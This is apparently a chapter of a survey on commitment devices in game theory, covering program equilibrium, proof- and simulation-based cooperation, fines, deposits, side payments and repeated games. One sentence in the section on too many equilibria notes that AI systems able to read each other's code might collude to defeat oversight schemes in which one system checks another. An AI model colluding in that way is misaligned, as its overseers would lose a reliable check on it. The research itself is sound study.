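The two numbers must stay hidden until both players have committed, or whoever submits last can choose the winner. Kalai and colleagues suggest sealed envelopes, or a cryptographic substitute in which each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can tell which, but the player can prove it later by revealing the factors. The contract then depends on whether both players used the same number of primes.

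Fallback moves can require secrecy as well. In a variant of the game, two players who fight must also choose a style, and one wins if the styles match while the other wins if they differ. The only effective punishment is to pick a style at random. A device that could read the punisher's chosen style would respond to it and weaken the threat, so the theorem's devices can compare plans but cannot react to each other's fallback moves.

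### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz had proposed a more concrete version of conditional commitment in 2004, called program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then moves for the player. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

For the prisoner's dilemma, the program can be one line long. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If only one does, it defects against the other player, who gets at most 1. McAfee and Howard had both described this program in the 1980s.

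Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates. Under some restrictions that ensure the programs finish running, a set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it gives every player at least its security level and the players can produce it by randomising independently. The last condition makes the theorem weaker than the one Kalai and colleagues proved. For the variant of fight-or-relinquish with styles, Kalai and colleagues calculate that the best equal payoff is 3⅛ in Tennenholtz's setting and 5 with a jointly controlled lottery.

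A more practical weakness is that checking for identical code is extremely fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one of the programs, which doesn't change how it runs but makes the two programs defect against each other. Two programmers who had the same idea independently would almost certainly write different code, so both would get 1. The devices of Kalai and colleagues have the same fault, since they fall back on punishment unless the plans match exactly.

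### Proofs and simulations

A cares how B's program will behave, and two groups of researchers have tried to make programs respond to each other's behavior instead of the text of their code. One approach uses mathematical proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without having the same code and that never cooperate with a defector. The simplest of these programs searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it doesn't.

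Two such programs can cooperate even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a formal system can prove that "if statement P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with a copy of itself. It follows from the code that if P is provable, the program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so the search succeeds and both copies cooperate.

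A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but Andrew Critch showed that the argument still works if the limit on proof length is large enough. The harder problem is that little can be proved about many programs. Cooper and colleagues note that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) takes the other approach, running the opponent's program to see what it does. The paper's program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies its move. The ε keeps two of these programs from simulating each other forever. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a simulation, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on back up the chain. If ε is 0.1, a chain averages ten runs.

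A large ε also lets an opponent exploit the program. Suppose the opponent defects with a small probability. With these payoffs, it gains 2 each time, because it gets 5 instead of 3. But with probability 1 − ε the program simulates the opponent and copies the result, and the simulated opponent defects as often as the real one. Each copied defection lowers the opponent's payoff by 3. Defecting occasionally is therefore unprofitable if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, so ε must be no more than ⅓.

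*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that different kinds of robust program can cooperate with each other, which makes them more useful than if each kind cooperated only with its own. The paper considers Oesterheld's simulating program and three proof-based ones, including a "prudent" program designed to exploit opponents that cooperate with everybody. All four cooperate with each other if ε is small and the prudent program tolerates it, but none of them cooperates with the program that checks for identical code.

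The default move matters, however. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles what happens, in its formal system, when a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. The program that defects by default never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one defecting. It gets 5 and the other gets 0.

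### More than two players

With three players, simulation may never finish. If each program simulates two others, and each of those simulates two more, the number of simulations can grow faster than the random stops reduce it. When ε is 0.1, Cooper and colleagues' formula implies that the process has at most a one-in-nine chance of finishing.

In their solution, each program first draws a random "time step". A program on the first step acts immediately. A program on a later step simulates the others, but feeds them random numbers that place them on earlier steps, so the chain of simulations must end. This amounts to simulating a repeated game. If all the programs can read the same sequence of random numbers, this method can achieve any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than its security level.

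Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which programs that learn about each other only by simulation cannot sustain cooperation without shared random numbers, subject to a mild condition on when the programs stop. Three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. One or two defectors can usually take 14 each and leave the rest with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, though, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. Two loyal pirates could deter a defector by both hiring lawyers, but each runs its own simulations, so one may detect the defection when the other misses it, and a single lawyer doesn't help. A pirate who defects three quarters of the time can therefore average more than 10.6 gold pieces.

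### When a change of program goes unnoticed

All these programs see the opponent's full code. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only partial information, such as some test results. They say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always swap its program for one that makes any move the player likes and looks the same to the opponent. If both players can do this, the program equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's Nash equilibria without randomisation, because a program cannot reward or punish a difference it does not detect. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect. A later section covers how much players can see of each other's commitments.

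### Too many equilibria

The folk theorems show that good outcomes are possible, not that they will occur. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium when the players can submit programs, because if B's program defects against everyone, A can do no better than submit one that does the same. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises is also a program equilibrium, however much information the programs have. In the lawyers' table, it is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire tough lawyers, and also for both to hire flexible ones. A spouse might still prefer the flexible lawyer because it is never the worse choice, but a larger set of devices may not contain such an option.

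Some of the equilibria are worse than having no devices at all. In the ultimatum game, A gets 3 and B gets 1 if nobody can commit. The commitment folk theorem also allows an equilibrium in which, a third of the time, A offers 3 and B accepts, and the rest of the time B rejects A's offer. On average A gets ⅓ and B gets 1, and most of the four units are wasted. Neither player gains by abandoning this plan alone. If A did, B would reject every offer and A would get 0. If B did, A would offer 1, so B would get at most 1. Because the devices are voluntary, each player is guaranteed its security level, but that can be far below what it would get without devices.

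Players who both want an efficient result can still miss it. In fight-or-relinquish, suppose A submits a plan that lets it win the lottery 80% of the time, for average payoffs of 8 to A and 2 to B, and B submits the mirror image. Each plan is part of some equilibrium, but the two don't match, so both players fight and get 2. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria need a high degree of coordination. They compare this to an estate agent's office with a vast stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller happen to sign the same one. They think it fairly likely that talking first, as people do in practice, would solve the problem. That seems right when one contract stands out as fair, but when each side has its own idea of what is fair, talking may only reveal the disagreement. A later section covers commitments that clash.

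Cooperation between the players can also harm people outside the game. If shops promise to match any competitor's price, charging the monopoly price becomes each shop's best choice whatever the others do, and customers pay more. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in program equilibrium for a similar reason. Some methods of overseeing AI systems rely on one system checking another, but systems that can read each other may be able to collude instead.

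### Private information

So far both players have known all the payoffs. Bargaining often breaks down because players lack this information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example about war to show why ordinary conditional commitments may not be enough.

Country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 2's army may be weak or strong, and only country 2 knows which. Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and country 2 would win with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.7 if strong. A weak country 2 would accept 0.2, but a strong one would accept no less than 0.6. If country 1 thinks there is only a one in four chance that country 2 is strong, it does best by offering 0.2 and risking war. It expects 0.65 from that offer, and only 0.4 from one that both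 types would accept. So a strong country 2 fights, and the two sides together lose 0.2.

A strong country 2 could invite inspectors to verify its strength. But the inspectors would also learn where its defences have a weak point, which country 1 could then attack. So country 2 keeps them out, and the war happens even though country 2 could have proved its strength.

In 2013, Françoise Forges extended the commitment folk theorem to games with private information. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, players in her model cannot verify what others tell them, so her equilibria must be *incentive compatible*, meaning nobody gains by pretending to be a different type. This rules out many good deals. Suppose the countries agreed that country 2 would get 0.7 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country 1 and a strong country 2 would each be 0.1 better off than if they fought, but a weak country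 2 would claim to be strong to get 0.7.

DiGiovanni and Clifton add devices that can disclose verified information conditionally. For example, country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device is bound to offer the agreed share and not to exploit the weak point. These devices remove the incentive-compatibility requirement. Feasible payoffs can then arise in equilibrium if and only if each player, knowing its own type, gets at least what it could get if the others pooled their information to punish it and told it nothing. These payoffs include every efficient outcome that meets this minimum.

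They also turn the idea into a program based on Oesterheld's simulation program. Their version cooperates and discloses if it finds that the others do, and it uses a shared random signal so that all the simulations stop together. The result is only approximately an equilibrium. A player might gain by deviating, but by no more than the game's largest payoff times (1 − ε)⁻² − 1, or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 0.01. More awkwardly, showing someone your source code may reveal the information you meant to disclose conditionally. They suggest keeping strategy and private information in separate modules, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed system that reports only the devices' outputs. They describe the scheme as an ideal that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time could meet.

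### Committing in turn

If the folk theorems allow too many outcomes, one response is to design a commitment process that allows only good ones. Itai Arieli, Yakov Babichenko and Moshe Tennenholtz took this approach in 2017 with a class of procedures they called DFS mechanisms. According to *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018), they found that such a mechanism can always deliver an efficient outcome for two players, provided that nobody is indifferent between two outcomes unless everybody is. They also found that no DFS mechanism can guarantee efficiency for four or more players, while the three-player case remained open.

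Xiong claims, in a draft he marks as preliminary and incomplete, that a different procedure works for any number of players. The players negotiate for up to a fixed number of rounds. In each round they take turns proposing their own commitments, then vote in turn on the whole package. The package binds them if everyone votes yes. Otherwise they move to the next round, and if the last round fails, they play the game without commitments.

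In the prisoner's dilemma, one round is enough to reach cooperation. Suppose A proposes to cooperate. If B then proposes to defect, A votes no, and both defect and get 1 each. B does better by proposing to cooperate, which both accept, and each gets 3. If A proposed to defect instead, it would get at most 1, because B would never vote for a package that gave B 0, so A proposes to cooperate.

The general argument works the same way. Any player can vote no in the first round and get what they would have got with one fewer round, so adding a round never hurts anyone. If the outcome is inefficient, some package would make everyone better off, and Xiong shows by backward induction that an extra round then raises every player's payoff. Because a finite game has finitely many outcomes, these improvements must stop, and they can stop only at an efficient outcome. The proof needs one more round than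 the game has outcomes.

The right to vote no also protects players from the one-sided threats described in the previous section. In the ultimatum game, B might propose to reject any offer of 1. A votes no, the talks end without agreement, and the players divide the units 3 to 1, as they would have without the talks. The procedure removes waste without leaving anyone worse off.

However, Xiong proves this version for games in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. To guarantee efficiency in every equilibrium when moves can be simultaneous, he adds a severe penalty for everyone if the talks fail. In the prisoner's dilemma with a single round of talks, neither player would risk the penalty by voting no, so B could answer A's offer to cooperate by proposing to defect. A would foresee this and propose to defect too, and both would get 1. With two rounds, a no vote in the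 first leads to 1 each instead of the penalty, so A can again refuse a package that gives it 0, and they agree on 3 each.

The procedure also needs a planner who can impose it and stop the players from binding themselves before the talks begin. If B could deploy a machine before the first round that rejects 1, A's vote would no longer protect A, because B's threat would already be in place in the game that follows a no vote.

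## How large fines and deposits must be, and who accepts them

The lawyers and programs in the previous section chose moves for the players. An enforcer can instead let the players choose, then take money from those who defect or pay those who cooperate. This is a simpler job for the machine, which only has to observe what happened and move money. But the sums have to be large enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and the players have to agree to them.

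### The smallest fine that works

Suppose A and B choose at the same time in the prisoner's dilemma, and an enforcer destroys a fixed amount of money belonging to any player who defects. Without the fine, each player gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. A fine above 2 outweighs both gains, so each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The one-sided fine described earlier only had to exceed 1 because A kept defecting.

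With a fine between 1 and 2, each player wants to defect if the other cooperates, but not if the other defects. If the fine is 1.5, a player who defects against a cooperator still gets 3.5, but one who defects against a defector gets −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from cooperating. A fine below 1 is worse than no fine, because both players still defect and then pay it.

### When the enforcer makes mistakes

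Suppose the enforcer catches a defection with probability 0.9 and wrongly fines a cooperator with probability 0.05. A fine of *F* then costs a defector 0.9*F* on average and a cooperator 0.05*F*, so defecting adds only 0.85*F* to a player's expected fines. For this to exceed 2, *F* must exceed 2 ÷ 0.85, or about 2.35. At that level, each cooperator loses about 0.12 on average, which lowers the value of mutual cooperation from 3 to about 2.88.

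In general, the fine must exceed 2 divided by the difference between the probability of fining a defector and the probability of fining a cooperator. An enforcer that fines 60% of defectors and 30% of cooperators needs a fine of about 6.67. Cooperators would then lose 2 each on average, which leaves them with 1, the same as if they had both defected with no enforcer. A destructive fine is therefore worth having in this game only if the enforcer is more than twice as likely to fine a defector as a cooperator.

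Missed defections are less harmful than false alarms. An enforcer that catches only half of all defectors but never fines a cooperator needs a fine above 4. But an enforcer can take only what it controls, so a deposit of 3 would not be enough.

### Where the money goes

The enforcer could also hand a defector's deposit to the other player, or pay players for cooperating. The table compares these arrangements when the amount is 2.5, with A's payoff first. The last column uses the error rates of 0.9 and 0.05.

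| | Both cooperate | A defects, B cooperates | Both defect | Both cooperate, average with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine that destroys the money | 3, 3 | 2.5, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 | 2.88 each |
| Deposit forfeited to the other player | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 | 3 each |
| Reward paid by the other player | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 | 3 each |
| Reward paid by an outsider | 5.5, 5.5 | 5, 2.5 | 1, 1 | 5.38 each |

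The amount must exceed 2 in every row, or about 2.35 with errors. Forfeited deposits and mutual rewards lead to the same payoffs, and both compensate a cooperator who meets a defector. But if the enforcer makes no mistakes, no deposit is forfeited as long as both players cooperate, whereas rewards change hands every time.

When forfeits go to the other player, wrongful ones cancel out on average, because each player is as likely to receive one as to pay one. But each player also profits when the enforcer wrongly punishes the other, which gives both a reason to provoke mistakes. A fine that destroys the money doesn't create this incentive. It also works when the players have no way to pay each other. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) gives the example of the prisoners in the original prisoner's dilemma, neither of whom can offer to serve the other's sentence.

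An outside sponsor would have to pay more than 4 in total to raise the players' combined earnings from 2 to 6 in the prisoner's dilemma, so it would spend more than cooperation creates. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a cheaper method due to Monderer and Tennenholtz, in which the sponsor promises payments only for outcomes that the promises themselves prevent, and so never has to pay. This can make each player's part in an existing Nash equilibrium their best choice whatever the others do. But mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so the sponsor has to pay to bring it about.

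### Signing together or separately

A jointly adopted enforcer takes effect only if both players sign up to it. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If B refuses, A's signature has no effect, so signing never leaves A worse off. The same is true for B. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) models such deals, which can include a payment from one player to the other. Like the matching plans of Kalai and colleagues, a deal takes effect only if both players propose the same one.

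Now suppose each player decides separately whether to accept a fine for defecting. A player who accepts will cooperate, and one who refuses will defect, so this choice has the same payoffs as the original prisoner's dilemma. Both players therefore refuse the fine and then defect. A could avoid this by making its fine depend on B accepting one too, but that amounts to joint adoption.

### Promises that tilt the game

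Players might do better by promising to reward each other, but Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed that the outcome can still be inefficient, even when everyone has complete information and contracts are free. In their model, the players simultaneously announce binding promises to pay each other, which can depend on anyone's moves, and then play the game. Their result contrasts with Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that people will contract their way to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing.

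In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating. This is just enough to remove the temptation to defect, and both can get 3. However, Jackson and Wilkie point out, using an example with slightly different payoffs, that a player can gain by making a different promise. The same is true here if B still promises to pay A 2 for cooperating, while A promises to pay B 1.1 for each player who cooperates, including A itself.

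| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2.8, 3.2 | 0.9, 4.1 |
| A defects | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by defecting whatever B does. B expects this and cooperates, because cooperating gets it 1.1 and defecting gets it 1. A ends up with 3.9 instead of 3, and the combined total falls from 6 to 5. A promises to pay B if A cooperates because this cancels part of the reward B had offered, so B can be sure A will defect.

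B could do the same to A. Jackson and Wilkie define a player's "solo payoff" as the most it could secure, or come arbitrarily close to securing, if it were the only one making promises. With two players, an outcome can be an equilibrium only if each gets at least its solo payoff. Here each player's solo payoff is 4, because it could promise to pay the other just over 1 for cooperating, and then defect itself. They would need a total of 8, but their payoffs never add up to more than 6. So whatever they promise, at least one of them would gain by changing its promises.

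The result depends on the exact payoffs. If a player got 4 instead of 5 by defecting against a cooperator, the solo payoff would be 3, and Jackson and Wilkie show that mutual cooperation could then survive. An outcome that is efficient for the players may also be bad for everyone else. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, two firms that compete on price can use promises to sustain the monopoly price, but two firms that compete on quantity cannot sustain the equivalent collusion.

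A promise of payment can change the outcome of a game even if the payment is never made. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If only the first driver swerves, it gets 1 and the second gets 2. If only the second swerves, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If neither swerves, both get −10. The first driver promises to pay the second 20 if only the first swerves. Swerving alone would now leave the first driver with −19, which is worse than a crash, so it will drive straight. The second driver therefore swerves, and the first gets 2 and pays nothing. Their combined payoff is 2, but it would have been 3 if only the first had swerved.

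### A subsidy as a threat

An outsider with no stake in the game can also exploit binding contracts. In *Game Manipulators*, Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues (2023) analyse the following game, with Row's payoff listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
| Bottom | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Row does better by playing Bottom whatever Column does, so Column plays Right and both get 10. An outsider then makes a binding offer to Row. Unless Row pays the outsider 3, the outsider will pay Row 2 whenever Row plays Top.

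If Row declines, the subsidy makes Top the better move for Row in both columns. Column foresees this and switches to Left, so Row gets only 6, including the subsidy. If Row accepts, play stays at Bottom and Right, and Row keeps 7 after paying the fee. Row is therefore willing to pay 3 to avoid a subsidy. Limiting enforcers to rewards does not prevent extortion, because a reward can change how other players treat the player who receives it.

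The offer has to be binding because, once Row had declined it, the outsider would prefer to keep its money. Ramírez and colleagues note that in the past the outsider could have deposited the 2 with a notary. A smart contract can do the same without a third party, which they think could make such schemes more common.

Row can defend itself by declining the offer and making its own binding promise to pay 2 to Column for playing Right. Row then plays Top and Column plays Right, so Row gets 9, Column gets 15 and the outsider loses 2. A second outsider can exploit the first by demanding 2 from it and threatening to pay Column to play Right if the first outsider refuses. The first outsider gives in and keeps only 1 of the 3 it collects from Row.

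Ramírez and colleagues also simulated players that learn by trial and error, favoring options that had given them high payoffs. Row learned to decline the first outsider's offer and play Top. Row got 6 instead of 7, but the outsider lost 2 and would have done better making no offer. Declining and then playing Top has a high average payoff across Column's options, though accepting has a higher payoff once Column has adapted. The simulation covers only one game, but it suggests that extortion designed for a calculating victim can fail against one that learns from experience.

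### Stopping further promises

A joint agreement can prevent the tilting described above if neither player can drop out. Suppose both players have accepted a fine of 2.5 for defecting. A can still promise B money, but A can now get at most 2.5 by defecting, so it has no reason to give up the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation. When the players made separate promises, A could replace its own promise.

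Jackson and Wilkie suggest two further safeguards, a contract that bars the parties from making any others and one that splits the total payoff evenly. They also find that a third party helps. If A promises to forfeit a large sum to B for defecting, B can undo the commitment by promising to pay the money back. If A would also forfeit the same sum to an escrow agent, B would have to refund both amounts after receiving only one. Mutual cooperation can then survive in the prisoner's dilemma if the agent has no other interest in the game. But if B and the agent act together, they can undo A's commitment.

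Other proposals change how the players negotiate. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* finds that in some dilemmas a series of unconditional offers cannot lead to cooperation, and proposes offers that become binding only if the other player makes a specified counter-offer. According to *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013), negotiations with conditional offers lead to an efficient result if delay does not reduce the players' payoffs and the players never change their rules for accepting offers. If the players can change those rules, inefficient equilibria remain. Giving both players a right to opt out guarantees each at least its expected payoff from the original game.

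The order of promises may also matter. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that taking turns preserves more efficient equilibria, of a certain type, than making promises simultaneously. Jackson and Wilkie had thought the order largely unimportant as long as each player could respond to the other.

Geffner and colleagues have players build up their promises gradually. Each round caps how much a player can promise, and the next round takes place only if everyone agrees. In their example, two players get 0 each in the only equilibrium, but another outcome would give the first player 10 and the second −3. In each of six rounds, the first player promises to pay the second 1 more if they reach that outcome. They then play that outcome and get 4 and 3. If either deviates along the way, the other ends the talks and they return to the original equilibrium. The cap stops any single round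 of promises from destroying the equilibrium that serves as the punishment.

They prove that this method can improve on almost any equilibrium that falls short of the highest combined payoff. It doesn't need a final vote that can cancel everyone's contracts, a power they consider unrealistic. Like the folk theorems, their result leaves many equilibria to choose from, and they suggest splitting the gains equally by default.

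### How much the players must share

Players can also reduce the temptation to defect by sharing their earnings. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) ask how little players can share and still make cooperation each player's best choice, whatever the others do.

Suppose A and B each agree to keep a fraction *s* of their earnings and give the rest to the other. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5*s* by defecting, so cooperating earns A at least as much only if *s* is at most 0.6. If B defects, A gets 5(1 − *s*) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so *s* can be at most 0.8. To meet both limits, each player must give away at least 40% of its earnings. At exactly 40%, the payoffs are the same as when each player promised the other 2 for cooperating. In the version of the dilemma that Willis and colleagues use, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5, and the players can keep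 up to 75%.

With more players, each may give different shares of its earnings to different players. Willis and colleagues put these shares in a table with a row for each giver and a column for each recipient. They then use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, to maximise the smallest share that any player keeps of its own earnings. Each row must add up to 1, and once transfers are counted, no player may gain by defecting, whatever the others do. For *n* players, this second requirement produces *n* × 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> conditions. In their tests, the computing time roughly tripled with each extra player and reached 86 seconds for 17 players.

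The necessary transfers depend on who benefits from whose cooperation. In one game, each player's cooperation is worth 3 to a single neighbour in a ring, and a player gains 1 by defecting. However large the ring is, everyone can keep 75% of their own payoff if they give the rest to the player whose cooperation benefits them. If the benefit of 3 is spread evenly over all the other players, they can keep 60% in a group of three, 25% in a group of ten and about 3% in a group of a hundred.

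Players may refuse to sign a contract even if it resolves the dilemma. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate anyway would rather defect and take 4 than sign and get 3. The division of payoffs may also seem unfair. Willis and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns one player 9 and the other 3. The transfers in their contract leave both with 6, because giving any more back to the first player would tempt it to defect again. They suggest a "lawyer" could hold the surplus and return it only to players who had cooperated. The first player could then get 8 and the second 4, and neither would have a reason to defect.

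## What an enforcer adds when the game is repeated

When A and B expect to play the prisoner's dilemma many times, they can punish each other without a device, by refusing to cooperate later. How well this works depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a unit of payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 now. The discount factor also reflects the chance that there is a next round. If A would give a certain next round a weight of 0.9 but has a 40% chance of meeting B again, δ is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

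Under a rule called grim trigger, both players cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. Cooperating in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5, then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to defect forever can only lose by cooperating.

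*An efficient payment scheme for sustaining cooperation in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2025) gives the general formula for this threshold. It is the gain from defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating (here 5 − 3), divided by the difference between the payoff from defecting against a cooperator and the payoff from mutual defection (here 5 − 1).

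The repeated-game folk theorem extends this reasoning to every feasible outcome that respects the players' security levels. As Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Refundable Deposits*, the theorem holds for infinitely repeated games if the players are patient enough. Kalai and colleagues point out that their one-shot commitment devices reach the same set of payoffs, so an enforcer makes no new outcome possible for very patient players in a game with no known end. Adding an enforcer also does not remove the problem of too many equilibria, since defecting in every round remains one of them.

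### What a fine does to the threshold

Now add an enforcer that takes *F* from a player who defects while the other cooperates. It doesn't fine mutual defection, so the players can still punish each other for free. Defecting once is now worth 5 − *F* + δ/(1 − δ), and cooperation holds if

δ ≥ (2 − *F*) / (4 − *F*).

Without a fine, the threshold is one half. It falls to one third when *F* is 1 and to zero when *F* is 2, because a fine of 2 is large enough to work even when the game is played once. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest fine that works for players of a given patience.

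| Discount factor | Smallest fine |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 1.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.78 |
| 0 | 2 |

The player with a 40% chance of meeting B again needs a fine of about 0.88. Enforcers therefore matter most between impatient players or agents that change partners often.

Fining mutual defection too would make the punishment harsher, and a fine of 1 would lower the threshold to 1/4. But a fine above 1 would make defecting against a defector unprofitable, so mutual defection would no longer be a credible threat.

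A fine can help patient players too, by making their punishments shorter. Parilina and colleagues study a milder rule than grim trigger, in which players forgive a first defection after a set number of rounds but not a second. Each round of mutual defection lowers a player's payoff by 2, the same amount it gained by defecting, so one round of punishment would be enough if players did not discount the future. By their formula, the punishment must last two rounds when δ is 0.9 and three when δ is 0.6. With a fine of 1, one round is enough in both cases. Shorter punishments matter if players sometimes defect by accident, because each round also lowers the innocent player's payoff by 2.

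### When everyone knows the last round

Suppose A and B know that they will play exactly ten rounds, and they don't discount later payoffs. Round ten has no later round to influence, so both defect whatever has happened before. Nothing in round nine can then affect round ten, so both defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and each player gets 10 in total instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating throughout. Parilina and colleagues note that people in experiments often cooperate at least partly in such games, but a player who reasons this way would not.

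A can secure most of the gains from cooperation by committing alone. If A binds itself to grim trigger for all ten rounds, B cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, so A gets 27 and B gets 32. A prefers this to the 10 it would get without any commitment, though it would do better if B were the one to commit.

Commitments by both players can do better. *Unilateral commitment in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1998) adds an opening round in which each player may publicly bind itself to a subset of its strategies. If enough rounds follow, the players have reason to do so, and there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both cooperate to the end. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) also finds that the power to commit can make finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas efficient.

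With the running payoffs, separate commitments can succeed in the repeated game, although separately accepted fines failed in the one-shot game. Each player chooses whether to bind itself to cooperate in rounds nine and ten, provided nobody has defected before. If both do, they cooperate throughout and get 30 each. If only A does, A knows that B would defect in round ten, so by continuing to cooperate A can get at most 3, 3 and 0 in the last three rounds, a total of 6. By defecting in round eight, before its commitment takes effect, A can get 5, 1 and 1, a total of 7. A therefore defects in round eight, and cooperation unravels back to the first round. If A binds itself, then, B gets 10 by refusing to do the same and 30 by agreeing. B commits too because A can still defect in the earlier rounds, even though A's commitment doesn't depend on B's.

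### An enforcer for the last two rounds

Cooperation unravels because the last round has only one equilibrium. If that round had a good equilibrium and a bad one, the players could use the good one to reward earlier cooperation. An enforcer can add the good equilibrium by imposing a fine just above 2 for defecting against a cooperator in round ten. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria of that round.

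With δ at 0.9, a player who defects in round nine gains 2 and loses the equivalent of 1.8 in round ten, so a further fine of 0.2 is needed in round nine. A player who defects in round eight would lose the equivalent of 3.42 in later rounds, which already exceeds the gain. The enforcer therefore has to act only in the last two of the ten rounds. It must not fine mutual defection in round ten, because both players would then cooperate in that round even after a betrayal, and a defection in round nine would no longer be punished by defection in round ten.

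Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, describe a similar effect without a device. If the experience of cooperating makes defection less attractive, defecting alone may become unprofitable in the late rounds. The players can then punish an early defection by no longer cooperating.

Salizzoni and colleagues use deposits instead of fines. After each round, a player may deposit a set sum with a neutral intermediary, which keeps the money if the player deviates and otherwise returns it at the end of the game. Paying is in the players' own interest at every stage, so only the intermediary has to commit to anything before play begins, namely the refund rule.

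In a three-round game with δ = 0.9, for example, each player deposits 0.5 after the first round and 1.6 after the second.

1. In round three, cooperating gets a player 3 plus its refund of 2.1, or 5.1 in total. Defecting gets it 5.
2. In round two, a player that cooperates gets 3, pays in 1.6 and expects 5.1 in the next round, which is worth 5.99 altogether. Defecting is worth 5.9, because the player gets 5 now and 1 later and loses its first deposit.
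3. In round one, cooperating is worth about 7.89 and defecting about 6.71.

A player that skips a deposit also faces mutual defection from then on, so each deposit is worth paying. Because the deposits earn no interest, they cost each player about 0.24 in present value, compared with about 0.40 for a single deposit of 2.1 at the start. Salizzoni and colleagues show that if players spread their deposits over a longer game, this cost stays bounded while the total stake keeps growing. The method can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its worst Nash equilibrium payoff in a single round, provided the players are patient enough and the game is long enough.

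Parilina and colleagues achieve something similar by saving part of the players' joint earnings and paying it out in later rounds. Salizzoni and colleagues contrast their method with earlier schemes of this type, which withheld the money before the players received it. Withholding the money removes the players' choice over whether to pay in, but it requires an intermediary that controls their income.

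### Punishments that both players want to skip

Grim trigger has a weakness that subgame perfection does not account for. After A defects, both players get 1 in every round, when they could get 3 by cooperating. B might reasonably suggest that they resume cooperating, but if A expects this, the threat no longer deters A from defecting. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who believe they can cooperate will not give up on cooperation just because one of them cheated once.

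A subgame-perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if there is never a point at which both players would prefer to switch to another part of the same plan. Grim trigger fails this test because both players prefer its opening phase to its punishment phase. Playing the one-shot equilibrium in every round passes, but only because the plan contains nothing better to switch to.

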